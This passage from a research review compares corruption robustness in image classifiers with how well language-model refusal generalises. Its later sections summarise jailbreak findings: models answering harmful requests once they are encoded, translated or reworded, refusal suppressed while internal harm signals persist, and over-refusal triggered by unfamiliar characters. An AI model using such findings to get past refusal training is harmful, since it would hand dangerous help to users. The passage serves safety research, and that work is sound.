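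Three of the 15 original corruptions also fell below 0.6: brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). For brightness, Mintun and colleagues suggest that the feature vector may poorly represent a single property that varies so much from picture to picture. There may also have been little difference between training schemes to predict. In other experiments on CIFAR-10-C, a network with standard training was still 95 per cent accurate on the brightness corruption, so the schemes would differ only slightly and chance would have more influence on their order. That explanation does not work for pixelation, which reduced the same network's accuracy to 73 per cent.

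Across the 512 schemes, distance predicted error on fog reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.68, but it did not predict how AutoAugment would perform there.

### Fine detail and broad shading

The network with 95 per cent accuracy on brightness comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which offers another explanation. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail and texture. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Noise has a larger share of its energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, and most blurs remove or alter high frequencies. Fog and changes of contrast act mainly on low frequencies.

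Yin and colleagues proposed that a network trained on noisy pictures learns to disregard fine detail, because noise has made it unreliable, and comes to depend more on broad shading. It should then do better on any corruption that damages fine detail and worse on any that damages shading. Their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10-C mostly fit:

| Corruption | Standard training | Trained on Gaussian noise |
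|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% |

They tested the idea more directly by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures. The noise-trained network was far more resistant to fast waves than the standard one and somewhat less resistant to the very slowest. They also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network. Its accuracy rose on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast, as it had with noise training. Because the filter forces a network to rely on broad shading, this result supports the claim that such reliance causes the pattern.

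This account covers harm, which minimal sample distance leaves out. A large distance gives a reason to expect no help from augmentation, but no reason to expect harm, and training on noise lowered performance on contrast by 25 points. Harm was also fairly common in *AR2* (2025), which reports on networks that were each repaired for one ImageNet-C corruption and then tested on the other 14. Robustness declined in 72 of the 210 combinations and stayed the same or improved in the other 138. But in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning a newer type of network on blur or on noise neither helped nor hurt with the other.

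Yin and colleagues also found a case that their own account fails to predict. They trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If matching frequencies were enough, this should have improved the network's accuracy on fog. Instead, accuracy was lower than with standard training at all five severity levels, and at the highest it was 46 per cent, against 74 per cent. The network did become more resistant to other low-frequency noise. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to do without fine detail much more easily than without broad shading, because photographs contain much more broad shading. Whatever the reason, two transformations can match in frequency and still differ in some way that affects whether training on one helps with the other.

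It is better to combine the distance and frequency accounts than to choose between them. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure does not explain Stylized-ImageNet's decline on ImageNet-C-bar, so they turn to frequency themselves. Repainting a picture mainly alters texture, so it may help mostly with high-frequency corruptions, and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of those.

An experiment in an appendix to the frequency study bears on both. Yin and colleagues left out each of 13 corruptions in turn, training on the others at the same severity and testing on the missing one. The 2018 study had done this for only two kinds of noise. Yin and colleagues did not train specialist networks on the missing corruption for comparison, but such networks would probably not beat the 95.5 per cent accuracy that the networks in the experiment reached on clean pictures. Using that figure as the ceiling gives a minimum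 for the transferred share.

| Corruption left out | Standard training | Trained on the others | Transferred share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 93.4% | 0.93 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 90.2% | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 90.2% | 0.60 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 94.1% | below zero |

Training on relatives of a corruption can evidently give most of the benefit of training on the corruption itself. When shot noise was left out, the training data still included two other types of noise, but it had nothing as close to fog. The result for impulse noise differs sharply from the near-chance accuracy of the 2018 networks on their missing noise. That difference could be due to the tiny pictures used here, the much less destructive noise, or the second type of noise that remained in training. The minimum for fog is also weak evidence, because fog did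 so little damage that there were only about five points to gain.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, instead explain robustness by how close the augmented pictures stay to the originals. They argue that if training covers the immediate surroundings of each picture, the network ends up with weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, and that such weights cope better with every kind of shift. On CIFAR-10, two methods that produced almost no pictures near the originals gave little or no protection. But on ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment stayed almost equally close to the originals, yet AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score by 0.03 and DeepAugment by 12.7, so closeness can't explain the difference between them. The AugMix gain is also far below the one Mintun and colleagues measured, so its benefit must depend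 heavily on training details.

### Splitting the transformations themselves

Based on their results, Mintun and colleagues suggest treating robustness as a second learning problem on top of the ordinary one, with transformations in place of pictures. The augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are tiny. ImageNet-C contains tens of thousands of photographs but only 15 types of corruption, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, ordinary practice in machine learning would be to divide them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between methods and settings, and a test set for the final measurement.

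Repeating the training five times shows how much a score varies from run to run, which was a few tenths of a point for most methods in the comparison. It doesn't show how a method would do on ten other corruptions. Leaving out just two of the ten removed nearly all of Patch Gaussian's gain, so a result deserves less confidence than the small variation between runs suggests.

The three sets must also be unlike one another for the division to be useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes of colour saturation. Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the 15 in ImageNet-C for that purpose, but researchers still use them to test generalisation. In *BIRD* (2025), for example, networks learn from "teacher" networks trained on the ImageNet-C corruptions and are then tested on the extra four as held-out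 corruptions. Since the training corruptions already include three other kinds of noise, speckle noise tests at most whether robustness extends to a new member of a familiar family.

To test refusal the same way, developers would set aside whole families of rewriting before training. They would use one of these families to decide which variants to add and how many, and look at results on another only once, at the end. Holding back a few spellings or languages from families that are otherwise in the training data would repeat the weakness of the ImageNet-C rule. Checking that the families differ from one another would be harder than it is for images, because the distance measure was built for images and is sometimes wrong even for them.

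A test set also loses value as people make decisions based on it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, report results on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar and train on neither, which is sound practice for a single study. But over many studies, researchers will tend to keep methods that score well on both, gradually turning ImageNet-C-bar into a second validation set. New benchmarks can delay this only if they contain something new. Of the later benchmarks that Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) list in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, one uses the scene's three-dimensional layout to produce more realistic fog and blur. Another applies corruptions in pairs but takes them from the original ImageNet-C list, so methods that already suit ImageNet-C have an advantage.

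## Can broader augmentation or more data protect against distortions nobody listed?

Noise training can work much better than it did for the 2018 networks, which stayed close to chance on one kind of noise after training on another. Rusak and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that could already classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on Gaussian noise. They left half of the pictures clean and tuned the strength of the noise. Starting from random weights gave worse results.

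One of their networks was trained on Gaussian noise at the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses. Its accuracy rose from 27 to 65 per cent on shot noise and from 24 to 64 per cent on impulse noise, although its training included neither. Training directly on those noises would probably not raise accuracy above 76 per cent, the network's score on clean pictures. If 76 per cent is the ceiling, the transferred share is at least 0.77 for both noises.

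### Training against the most damaging noise

Gaussian noise is still a choice that a developer has to make. Rusak and colleagues also tried leaving part of that choice to a second network, a generator that turns random numbers into noise. The generator adjusts the noise to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier adjusts its weights to lower it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\,\big]\qquad\text{with }\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon$$

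Here φ is the generator's weights, p_φ is the noise distribution it produces, δ is one sample of noise, and ε fixes the sample's overall size. In ordinary augmentation the developer sets the probabilities Q in advance, but in this method they shift during training towards whatever noise currently does the most damage.

The generator has to draw the noise for every pixel independently from the same distribution. Gaussian and uniform noise both meet this requirement, and salt-and-pepper noise nearly does, because a very large positive or negative value turns a pixel white or black. The search therefore covers several familiar kinds of noise, and the generator settled on quite different distributions during training. Rusak and colleagues regularly restarted it from scratch and mixed in noise from its earlier versions to keep the classifier robust to them.

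It took 39 units of either Gaussian or uniform noise to make the standard network misclassify a typical picture. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise of a single strength raised that amount to 75 for both kinds of noise, and training against the generator raised it to 137 for both.

The table gives accuracy on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Its last column is for ordinary adversarial training, which works differently.

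| Corruption | Standard training | Gaussian noise, five strengths | Learned noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 27% | 65% | 66% | 19% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 64% | 64% | 12% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% | 21% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Fog | 46% | 45% | 44% | 6% |
| Contrast | 39% | 41% | 43% | 8% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39% | 49% | 51% | 29% |

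On the benchmark's own noises, the learned noise did no better than Gaussian noise at several strengths, but it handled stronger noise better and gave somewhat higher accuracy on other corruptions. Average accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions rose from 42.3 to 47.7 per cent, a useful gain but much smaller than the gain of nearly 40 points on noise.

When Rusak and colleagues widened the search by letting the generator produce patterns up to three pixels across, accuracy on snow rose only from 36 to 39 per cent. They note that the learned patterns look like snow. A search like this can find distortions that the developer never named, but only those the generator's design allows.

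*VITA* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) used a broader mixture of alterations. It took the difference between a picture and a slightly altered copy, added that difference to another picture, and used a generative network to make the result look more natural. The alterations were small geometric changes and adversarial perturbations, and they excluded all 15 test corruptions. Average error on CIFAR-10-C across four network designs fell from 29.0 to 9.7 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for AugMix. This is strong evidence that a developer need not list every distortion. As with AugMix, though, the training alterations may still have included close relatives of the excluded corruptions.

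### Does protection against attacks reach anything else?

Ordinary adversarial training also minimises a worst case, but it searches for a separate small change to each picture instead of one noise distribution for all pictures. The change can form any pattern within a size limit. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, while an ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

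The network in the table's last column was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and its average accuracy on corruptions was ten points below the standard network's. Much of that gap reflects the network's lower accuracy in general. It classified about 60 per cent of clean pictures correctly, against about 75 for the standard network, and both networks kept roughly half of their clean accuracy on corrupted pictures. Lower general accuracy cannot explain why its accuracy collapsed on fog and contrast, but the frequency account can, if adversarial training made the network rely more on broad shading.

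Adversarial training does not always lower average accuracy on corrupted pictures. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, it reduced the error on corruptions from 29.0 to 27.2 per cent.

Protection does not transfer well between types of attack either. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) say in *Generalist++* that improving resistance to ℓ∞ attacks typically worsens resistance to ℓ2 attacks. They train separate copies of a network on clean pictures and on each type of attack, and periodically merge the copies by averaging their weights. They report that the merged network balances performance across these tasks better and copes with some unseen perturbations, but the developer still has to choose which types of attack to train on. Some of the conflict may be unavoidable. Rusak and colleagues recount that Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, for one simple task, robustness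 to ℓ∞ attacks does not transfer to rotations and shifts, or vice versa.

Training on noise gave some protection against adversarial attacks. Under a very weak ℓ∞ attack, the standard network was 18.1 per cent accurate, the network trained on learned noise was 28.6 per cent accurate, and the adversarially trained network was 58.5 per cent accurate. If adversarial training counts as the direct training, the transferred share is 0.26, meaning that training on learned noise gave 26 per cent of the accuracy gain from adversarial training.

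### Photographs that nobody altered

All of these tests apply a distortion by computer. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial distortions carries over to unaltered photographs that differ from the training set in some other way. One of their main tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered to reproduce the original ImageNet test set.

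Models that do better on the original test photographs also do better on the new ones, so a rise in accuracy on the new set may have nothing to do with robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore used a measure they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the original photographs, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β gives the expected accuracy on the new photographs for a given acc₁. They estimated β from 78 models with ordinary training. Suppose such models typically score 64 per cent on the new photographs if they score 76 on the originals. A model that scores 66 on the new photographs and 76 on the originals then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

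Taori and colleagues found that, among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). They concluded that existing methods for improving robustness did little to protect models against natural changes in the data.

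*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) disputed this with new test sets. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9 per cent of them. Adding speckle noise to the training pictures lowered the error rate only to 62.1 per cent, but combining AugMix with DeepAugment lowered it to 53.2 per cent, with almost no change in the error rate on ordinary photographs. The researchers also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too.

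Their other tests were less encouraging. They trained networks to identify types of business from pictures of North American shopfronts. On French shopfronts, the error rate was 56.7 per cent, about double the North American rate. AugMix reduced it to 55.4 per cent, while the other three augmentations raised it slightly. On clothing photographs that varied in viewpoint, zoom and other ways, no method helped much more than its improvement on ordinary test pictures would predict.

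The two groups disagree less about the facts than about how to interpret them. Taori and colleagues applied their own measure to ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points. What changed in a picture seems to matter more than whether a computer or a camera changed it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps when a shift alters texture and other local properties of the picture. Paintings and blurry photographs do that, but a shift to French architecture is a different kind of change. Augmentation may also have little to repair on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the drop in accuracy there is 3.6 points, rather than at least 11, after correcting for bias in how the photographs were selected.

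This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that similarity to the training distortions predicts the benefit. It is weaker evidence than theirs because nobody measured similarity before seeing the results. Their distance measure would be hard to use here, since it compares each picture with an altered copy of itself, and a painting of a lighthouse is not an altered copy of any photograph in the test set.

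### Does pretraining teach invariance or supply the missing style?

Much larger training sets were the main exception to Taori and colleagues' negative result, but size alone does not explain the gains. Several models trained on far more data had an effective robustness of 1 to 2 points on ImageNetV2, but for one trained on 300 million pictures it was slightly below zero. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Wang and colleagues also find, in their survey of work on corruptions, that robustness does not necessarily grow with model size or training data size.

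What the data contains seems to matter more than how much of it there is. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, pretraining on about ten times as many labelled pictures as standard ImageNet lowered the ImageNet-R error by only about one percentage point. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered a larger network's error from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent. But Instagram has many drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's collectors had tried to keep out. The network may have learned to ignore style, or it may have done better because it had trained on the styles in the test.

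Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations by controlling what went into pretraining. They used CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with captions, and LAION, a huge collection of these pairs from the web. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort about 200 million, which yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets.

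They then trained models from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures:

| Pretraining pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing some of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were around 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on an equally large random selection of pictures. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million pictures, although both kinds of model improved with more data.

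The classifier for photographs was 98 per cent precise on validation pictures. At that rate, roughly a million of the 57 million pictures would not be photographs. Any renditions among them would have helped the photographs-only model, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

The experiment also explains an earlier result. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and other researchers removed the LAION pictures most similar to the test pictures, and CLIP still did well on renditions. The later study found that the reduced training set still contained about 11 million renditions. The style was therefore well represented in training, and CLIP's performance did not show that it could generalise to a new style.

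Training on photographs did help with renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Broad pretraining may therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a missing style, even where it cannot replace those examples. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for other kinds of picture, but they removed only renditions. A similar experiment with blur, noise or compression faults would be needed to show how much a model's resistance to each depends on having trained on it.

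### Invariance for common classes and for rare ones

Even when a transformation is in the training data, it may appear much more often with some classes than with others. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied this with pictures of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. The largest class had 4,828 training examples and the smallest had five. They rotated each picture once at random, so a network saw thousands of rotated examples of the most common character but only five of the rarest. In other versions, they varied the background brightness or stroke thickness.

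They measured how much the networks' predicted probabilities changed when they transformed a test picture again, with zero meaning complete invariance. For all three transformations, the networks were much less invariant on the small classes. Showing examples from those classes more often late in training helped, but a clear difference remained.

The cause was mainly a lack of variety in the rare classes' training pictures. Zhou and colleagues built another version in which every class had the same number of original pictures and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies, and the pattern was the same. Repeating a rare example adds no information about how that character looks at other angles, and the network did not fully learn this from the common characters.

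A generative model could supply some of the variety that rare classes lack. Zhou and colleagues trained one on all the pictures without class labels, so that it would learn changes common to the classes, and used it to produce new versions of pictures from the rare classes. When the pictures varied in stroke thickness, average accuracy across the classes rose from 39.5 to 49.2 per cent. Augmenting with the true transformation raised it to 53.6 per cent, so the model achieved about 69 per cent of the possible gain. Accuracy on German traffic signs rose from 64 to 75 per cent. It did not improve on iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of more than 8,000 species, where Zhou and colleagues suspect that the generative model was too weak to vary a picture without losing what identified the species.

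Safety data are also a small part of a language model's training, and some types of harm have far fewer examples than others. If refusal behaves like these classifiers, a model could learn to ignore wording in requests about common harms but still depend on it for rare ones. Repeating the same few rare requests would not fix that. The comparison is loose, because Zhou and colleagues trained small networks to give a different answer for each class. A language model can give much the same refusal for every type of harm, which might make invariance easier to transfer. A direct test would keep the number of harmful requests equal across types of harm, vary only the number of rewordings for each, and compare refusal on new rewordings.

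## Why might a language model understand a rewritten request but fail to refuse it?

A language model that answers a reworded harmful request has usually understood it, which makes its failure different from an image classifier's. A classifier only has to recognise what is in the picture, so a wrong label means that recognition failed. When the 2018 networks fell close to chance on a type of noise missing from their training, they could no longer tell a dog from a truck. A language model has to understand a harmful request and then decline it, and it can fail to decline even when it has understood.

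A model can't give a useful answer to a request it doesn't understand, so a form it can't read poses less danger. A low attack success rate on an unusual encoding may therefore mean that the model didn't understand the requests rather than that it refused them. The rate can rise as the model improves, because it understands more of the requests.

The training objective does not determine how a classifier or a language model behaves on forms missing from its training data. A classifier often guesses when given an unfamiliar distortion, but a language model may still be fully able to help with a request in unfamiliar wording.

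### Pretraining covers more forms than safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes this failure to mismatched generalisation, and later work usually starts from that explanation. Pretraining uses much larger and more varied text data than safety training does. The model learns to read many languages, codes and formats from this data, and it also learns to follow instructions in them. If safety training covers only some of these forms, the model may follow harmful instructions in the rest.

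Wei and colleagues' clearest example is a standard computer encoding of text. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, could follow instructions written in it, and they answered encoded harmful requests that they refused in plain English. The researchers think it likely that the models learned the encoding during pretraining and that safety training contained no text this unnatural. They could not inspect the companies' training data, so this is an inference.

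Their attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful prompts they tested. That figure does not measure mismatched generalisation alone, because some of the attacks also relied on what they call competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

On this account, a larger model won't necessarily be safer. It can read more forms of a request, so the mismatch may grow unless safety training grows too. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues) also treats failure across inputs with the same meaning as a key reason attacks work. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues) tests for this failure with rule-based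 respellings.

### An artificial language with two words left out

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of hidden training data by training small language models on an artificial language. Each input begins with two task tokens, followed by 15 to 25 symbols of text. A probabilistic grammar generates the text, using rules that expand one symbol into several others. Each task token stands for a mapping that replaces every symbol with a different one, and the model has to apply the two mappings to the text in turn.

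In an ordinary request, the task might be "design" and the text "a bicycle". Whether a request is harmful depends on both parts. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is not. Jain and colleagues reproduced this dependence by dividing the grammar's branches into two groups. Most tasks were safe with text from one group and unsafe with text from the other. After the models had learned the language, safety fine-tuning trained them to output a "null" symbol for unsafe inputs and to carry out the task as before for safe ones.

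Safety fine-tuning left out two of the 12 task tokens. Each stood for the same mapping as one of the remaining ten, so the model had learned to refuse the same task under a different token. Similarly, a real model might learn to refuse a request in English and then receive it in a language that safety training left out.

To see what happened inside the models, Jain and colleagues compared the activity that each input x produced in a layer, a(x), with the average activity for safe inputs, μ_S, and for unsafe inputs, μ_U:

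$$\tau(x)=\|a(x)-\mu_U\|_2-\|a(x)-\mu_S\|_2$$

An input at distance 2 from the unsafe average and 5 from the safe average scores −3. A negative score therefore means the model represents the input more like an unsafe input than a safe one. Safety fine-tuning pushed the scores of safe and unsafe inputs apart, especially in deeper layers, and stronger training methods pushed them further apart. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models when they used ordinary English instructions.

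When unsafe inputs with the left-out tokens got past the safety training, the separation shrank, and the model's internal activity looked much more like its activity for safe inputs. The change that safety fine-tuning made to a layer's weights helps explain this. It had a large effect on ordinary unsafe inputs but almost none on safe ones. It also had little effect on the unsafe inputs that got past the training, so the model processed them much as it had before fine-tuning.

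The analysis included only successful attacks, so some resemblance to safe inputs is unsurprising. It describes what a failure looks like inside the model but doesn't measure how often a left-out token causes one. The artificial language may also make transfer harder than it is for real models. Its "unsafe" category had no meaning before safety fine-tuning, whereas a model pretrained on human writing has already been trained on a great deal of text about what hurts people.

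### Recognising harm without refusing

Real models can also fail to refuse when they have internal information about harm. In *SafeDepth* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the classifier would rank the harmful one higher about 95 per cent of the time at the best-reported layer. Yet the model gave harmful answers to 62 of 200 harmful prompts that its internal activity already registered as dangerous. The method studied in the paper varies how much computation the model spends on each token, so that failure rate may not apply to models that run every layer.

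*HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal correspond to separate directions in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), an attack suppressed refusal in a small Qwen model, but a monitor that read the model's harm signal still caught every harmful prompt in the test, with no false alarms. The attack interfered with the start of the model's answer and did not change the request, so the test can't show whether the signal would remain if the request were reworded.

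The model could therefore answer a rewritten request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, as in the artificial language, or because it represents the harm but doesn't connect it to refusal. Training on more variants might help with either problem. A detector that can identify harmful requests from the model's representations doesn't by itself prove that the model uses the same information when it responds.

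### Losing refusal while keeping the ability to do the task

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured comprehension and refusal in the same unfamiliar form, a simple, reversible character encoding. They first taught each model to work with the encoding, using fine-tuning for five models. They then tested each model on 100 school mathematics problems, 100 science questions and 100 harmful requests, both in plain text and encoded, and averaged the results over three runs.

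| Fine-tuned model | Mathematics, plain → encoded | Science, plain → encoded | Harmful answers, plain → encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 63% → 64% | 57% → 72% | 4% → 68% |
| Gemma-7B | 55% → 55% | 79% → 65% | 19% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% → 5% | 75% → 68% | 4% → 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% → 54% | 75% → 69% | 80% → 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% → 88% | 89% → 90% | 13% → 74% |

The models kept most of their ability on these tasks, apart from Qwen's collapse in mathematics, but four of the five lost most of their refusals. Mistral had few refusals to lose because it already answered 80 per cent of the harmful requests in plain text.

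A model can seem safe because it doesn't understand harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini solved none of the encoded problems and gave no harmful answers to encoded requests. After fine-tuning, it could read the encoding and answered 74 per cent of the harmful requests.

These figures need a large qualification, because a tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of encoded harmful examples. When Li and colleagues removed these examples, Llama3-8B still answered 40 per cent of encoded harmful requests, against 2 per cent in plain text. Its mathematics scores in the two formats were 64 and 67 per cent respectively. This is stronger evidence of mismatched generalisation, but the remaining encoded examples were all harmless, so the model may instead have learned to answer anything in the encoding. Fine-tuning on encoded harmful requests paired with refusals would distinguish a lack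 of safety training from a learned habit of answering.

A gap between understanding and refusal can appear without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues taught two commercial models the encoding through examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash lost only two points in mathematics, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2 to 43 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 12 per cent. The encoding also made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to agree with a user's mistaken view and to choose stereotyped answers, so the problem probably isn't limited to refusal.

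The comparison with vision is more accurate when the text is damaged. Li and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the encoded inputs to the version of Llama3-8B whose training had included harmful examples. With 5 per cent deletion, the model solved 62 per cent of the mathematics problems and answered 64 per cent of the harmful requests. With 40 per cent deletion, both rates fell to about 1 per cent because the model could no longer understand the inputs.

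At the highest level of random insertions, by contrast, the model solved none of the mathematics problems but still answered 36 per cent of the harmful requests. This may be because the model can get the gist of a request from a few legible words, but usually needs every number to solve a mathematics problem. Scores on one task are therefore an imperfect guide to whether the model can read another.

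### Five versions of the same request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested rewrites that are closer to ordinary use than encodings a model has to be taught. They took 370 harmful requests from standard test sets and wrote each in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent the same versions to five models. A sixth model, Claude, judged whether each response gave usable harmful information, and its judgements agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 185.

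The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer. The last column is from a parallel test of 250 harmless prompts and shows how many a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other form.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
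| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No reformulation was the most dangerous for every model. Of the 20 comparisons between a reformulation and the original, only GPT-4o-mini with Chinese translations showed a statistically significant increase in harmful answers, while five showed significant decreases. But the tests could easily have missed small effects, and the indirect questions kept the harmful intent only 82 per cent of the time, which probably made them look safer than they were.

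Even so, between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests were safe in the original wording and unsafe in another form. Random variation does not explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe.

The results also give some support to the idea that refusal follows meaning. If the five forms had failed independently, between 26 and 58 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, would have received a harmful answer in at least one form, but the actual range was 12 to 28 per cent. The models tended to fail on the same requests across forms, as they would if meaning largely determined their behaviour and wording decided the difficult cases. But the companies may well have included paraphrases and Chinese requests in their safety training, so the study measures how stable refusal was across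 forms, not how far it transferred to forms left out of training.

Unfamiliar forms can also make a model refuse too much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, with ordinary letters replaced by lookalike characters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 per cent of both, whereas in plain text it had refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B distinguished the two better when given the lookalike characters, refusing 91 per cent of the harmful requests and 30 per cent of the harmless ones, but a test with only harmful requests would have ranked Llama ahead.

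Llama evidently refused more because of the instructions announcing an encoding than because of the request or its encoded characters. Zhang and colleagues had placed the encoded text inside these instructions. When they kept the instructions but left the text unaltered, Llama still refused 83 per cent of the harmless requests.

### Two predictions about adding variants

The evidence supports two opposed predictions about augmentation. Refusal may transfer widely, because pretraining has already taught the model to represent the same meaning across many forms. Safety fine-tuning would then only have to connect harmful meaning to refusal, and the model would refuse harmful requests in any form it understands. Or refusal may stay narrow, because some cue in the wording, such as a word, a script or the grammatical mood, predicts refusal in the training data as well as harmful meaning does.

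Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, showed how easily models can learn to associate refusal with a single word. They fine-tuned models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with an explanation of why the request was dangerous. In one version of the data, they added a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", only where the request contained the word "shoot". Other versions did the same for "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal". They then tested the models on harmless questions that used these words.

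For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the stock refusal reduced helpful answers to questions with the chosen word by 14 points on average, and to questions with the other four words by about 2.5 points. The effect varied by word. Helpful answers to questions about "money" fell by 24 points when "money" was the chosen word and by 18 when any other word was chosen. Kim and Kim measured refusals of harmless questions, so the experiment shows that a word can trigger refusal but doesn't show that refusal disappears without it.

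A deliberately simple model shows how both predictions can follow from the same training. Suppose a refusal score adds up a weight for harmful meaning, w_m, and a weight for a cue in the wording, w_c. Training pushes the score to 1 for harmful requests. If every harmful training request has both features, training requires only that

$$w_m+w_c=1$$

A model can satisfy this condition by relying entirely on meaning or entirely on the cue. A held-out form keeps the meaning but lacks the cue, so its score is w_m, the weight on meaning, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

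Now suppose the developer trains on n variants, each with its own cue. A solution based on meaning needs one weight, while a solution based on cues needs n. Linear models trained from zero by gradient descent with a squared loss settle on the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is

$$w_m=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Adding more variants therefore makes the model rely more on meaning. This shift is slower if the cues are stronger than the meaning. With cues three times as strong, the weight on meaning is n/(n + 9). The shift also has a limit if the variants all share a cue, because that cue fits the data exactly as well as meaning does. The table gives the score for a harmful request in a held-out form.

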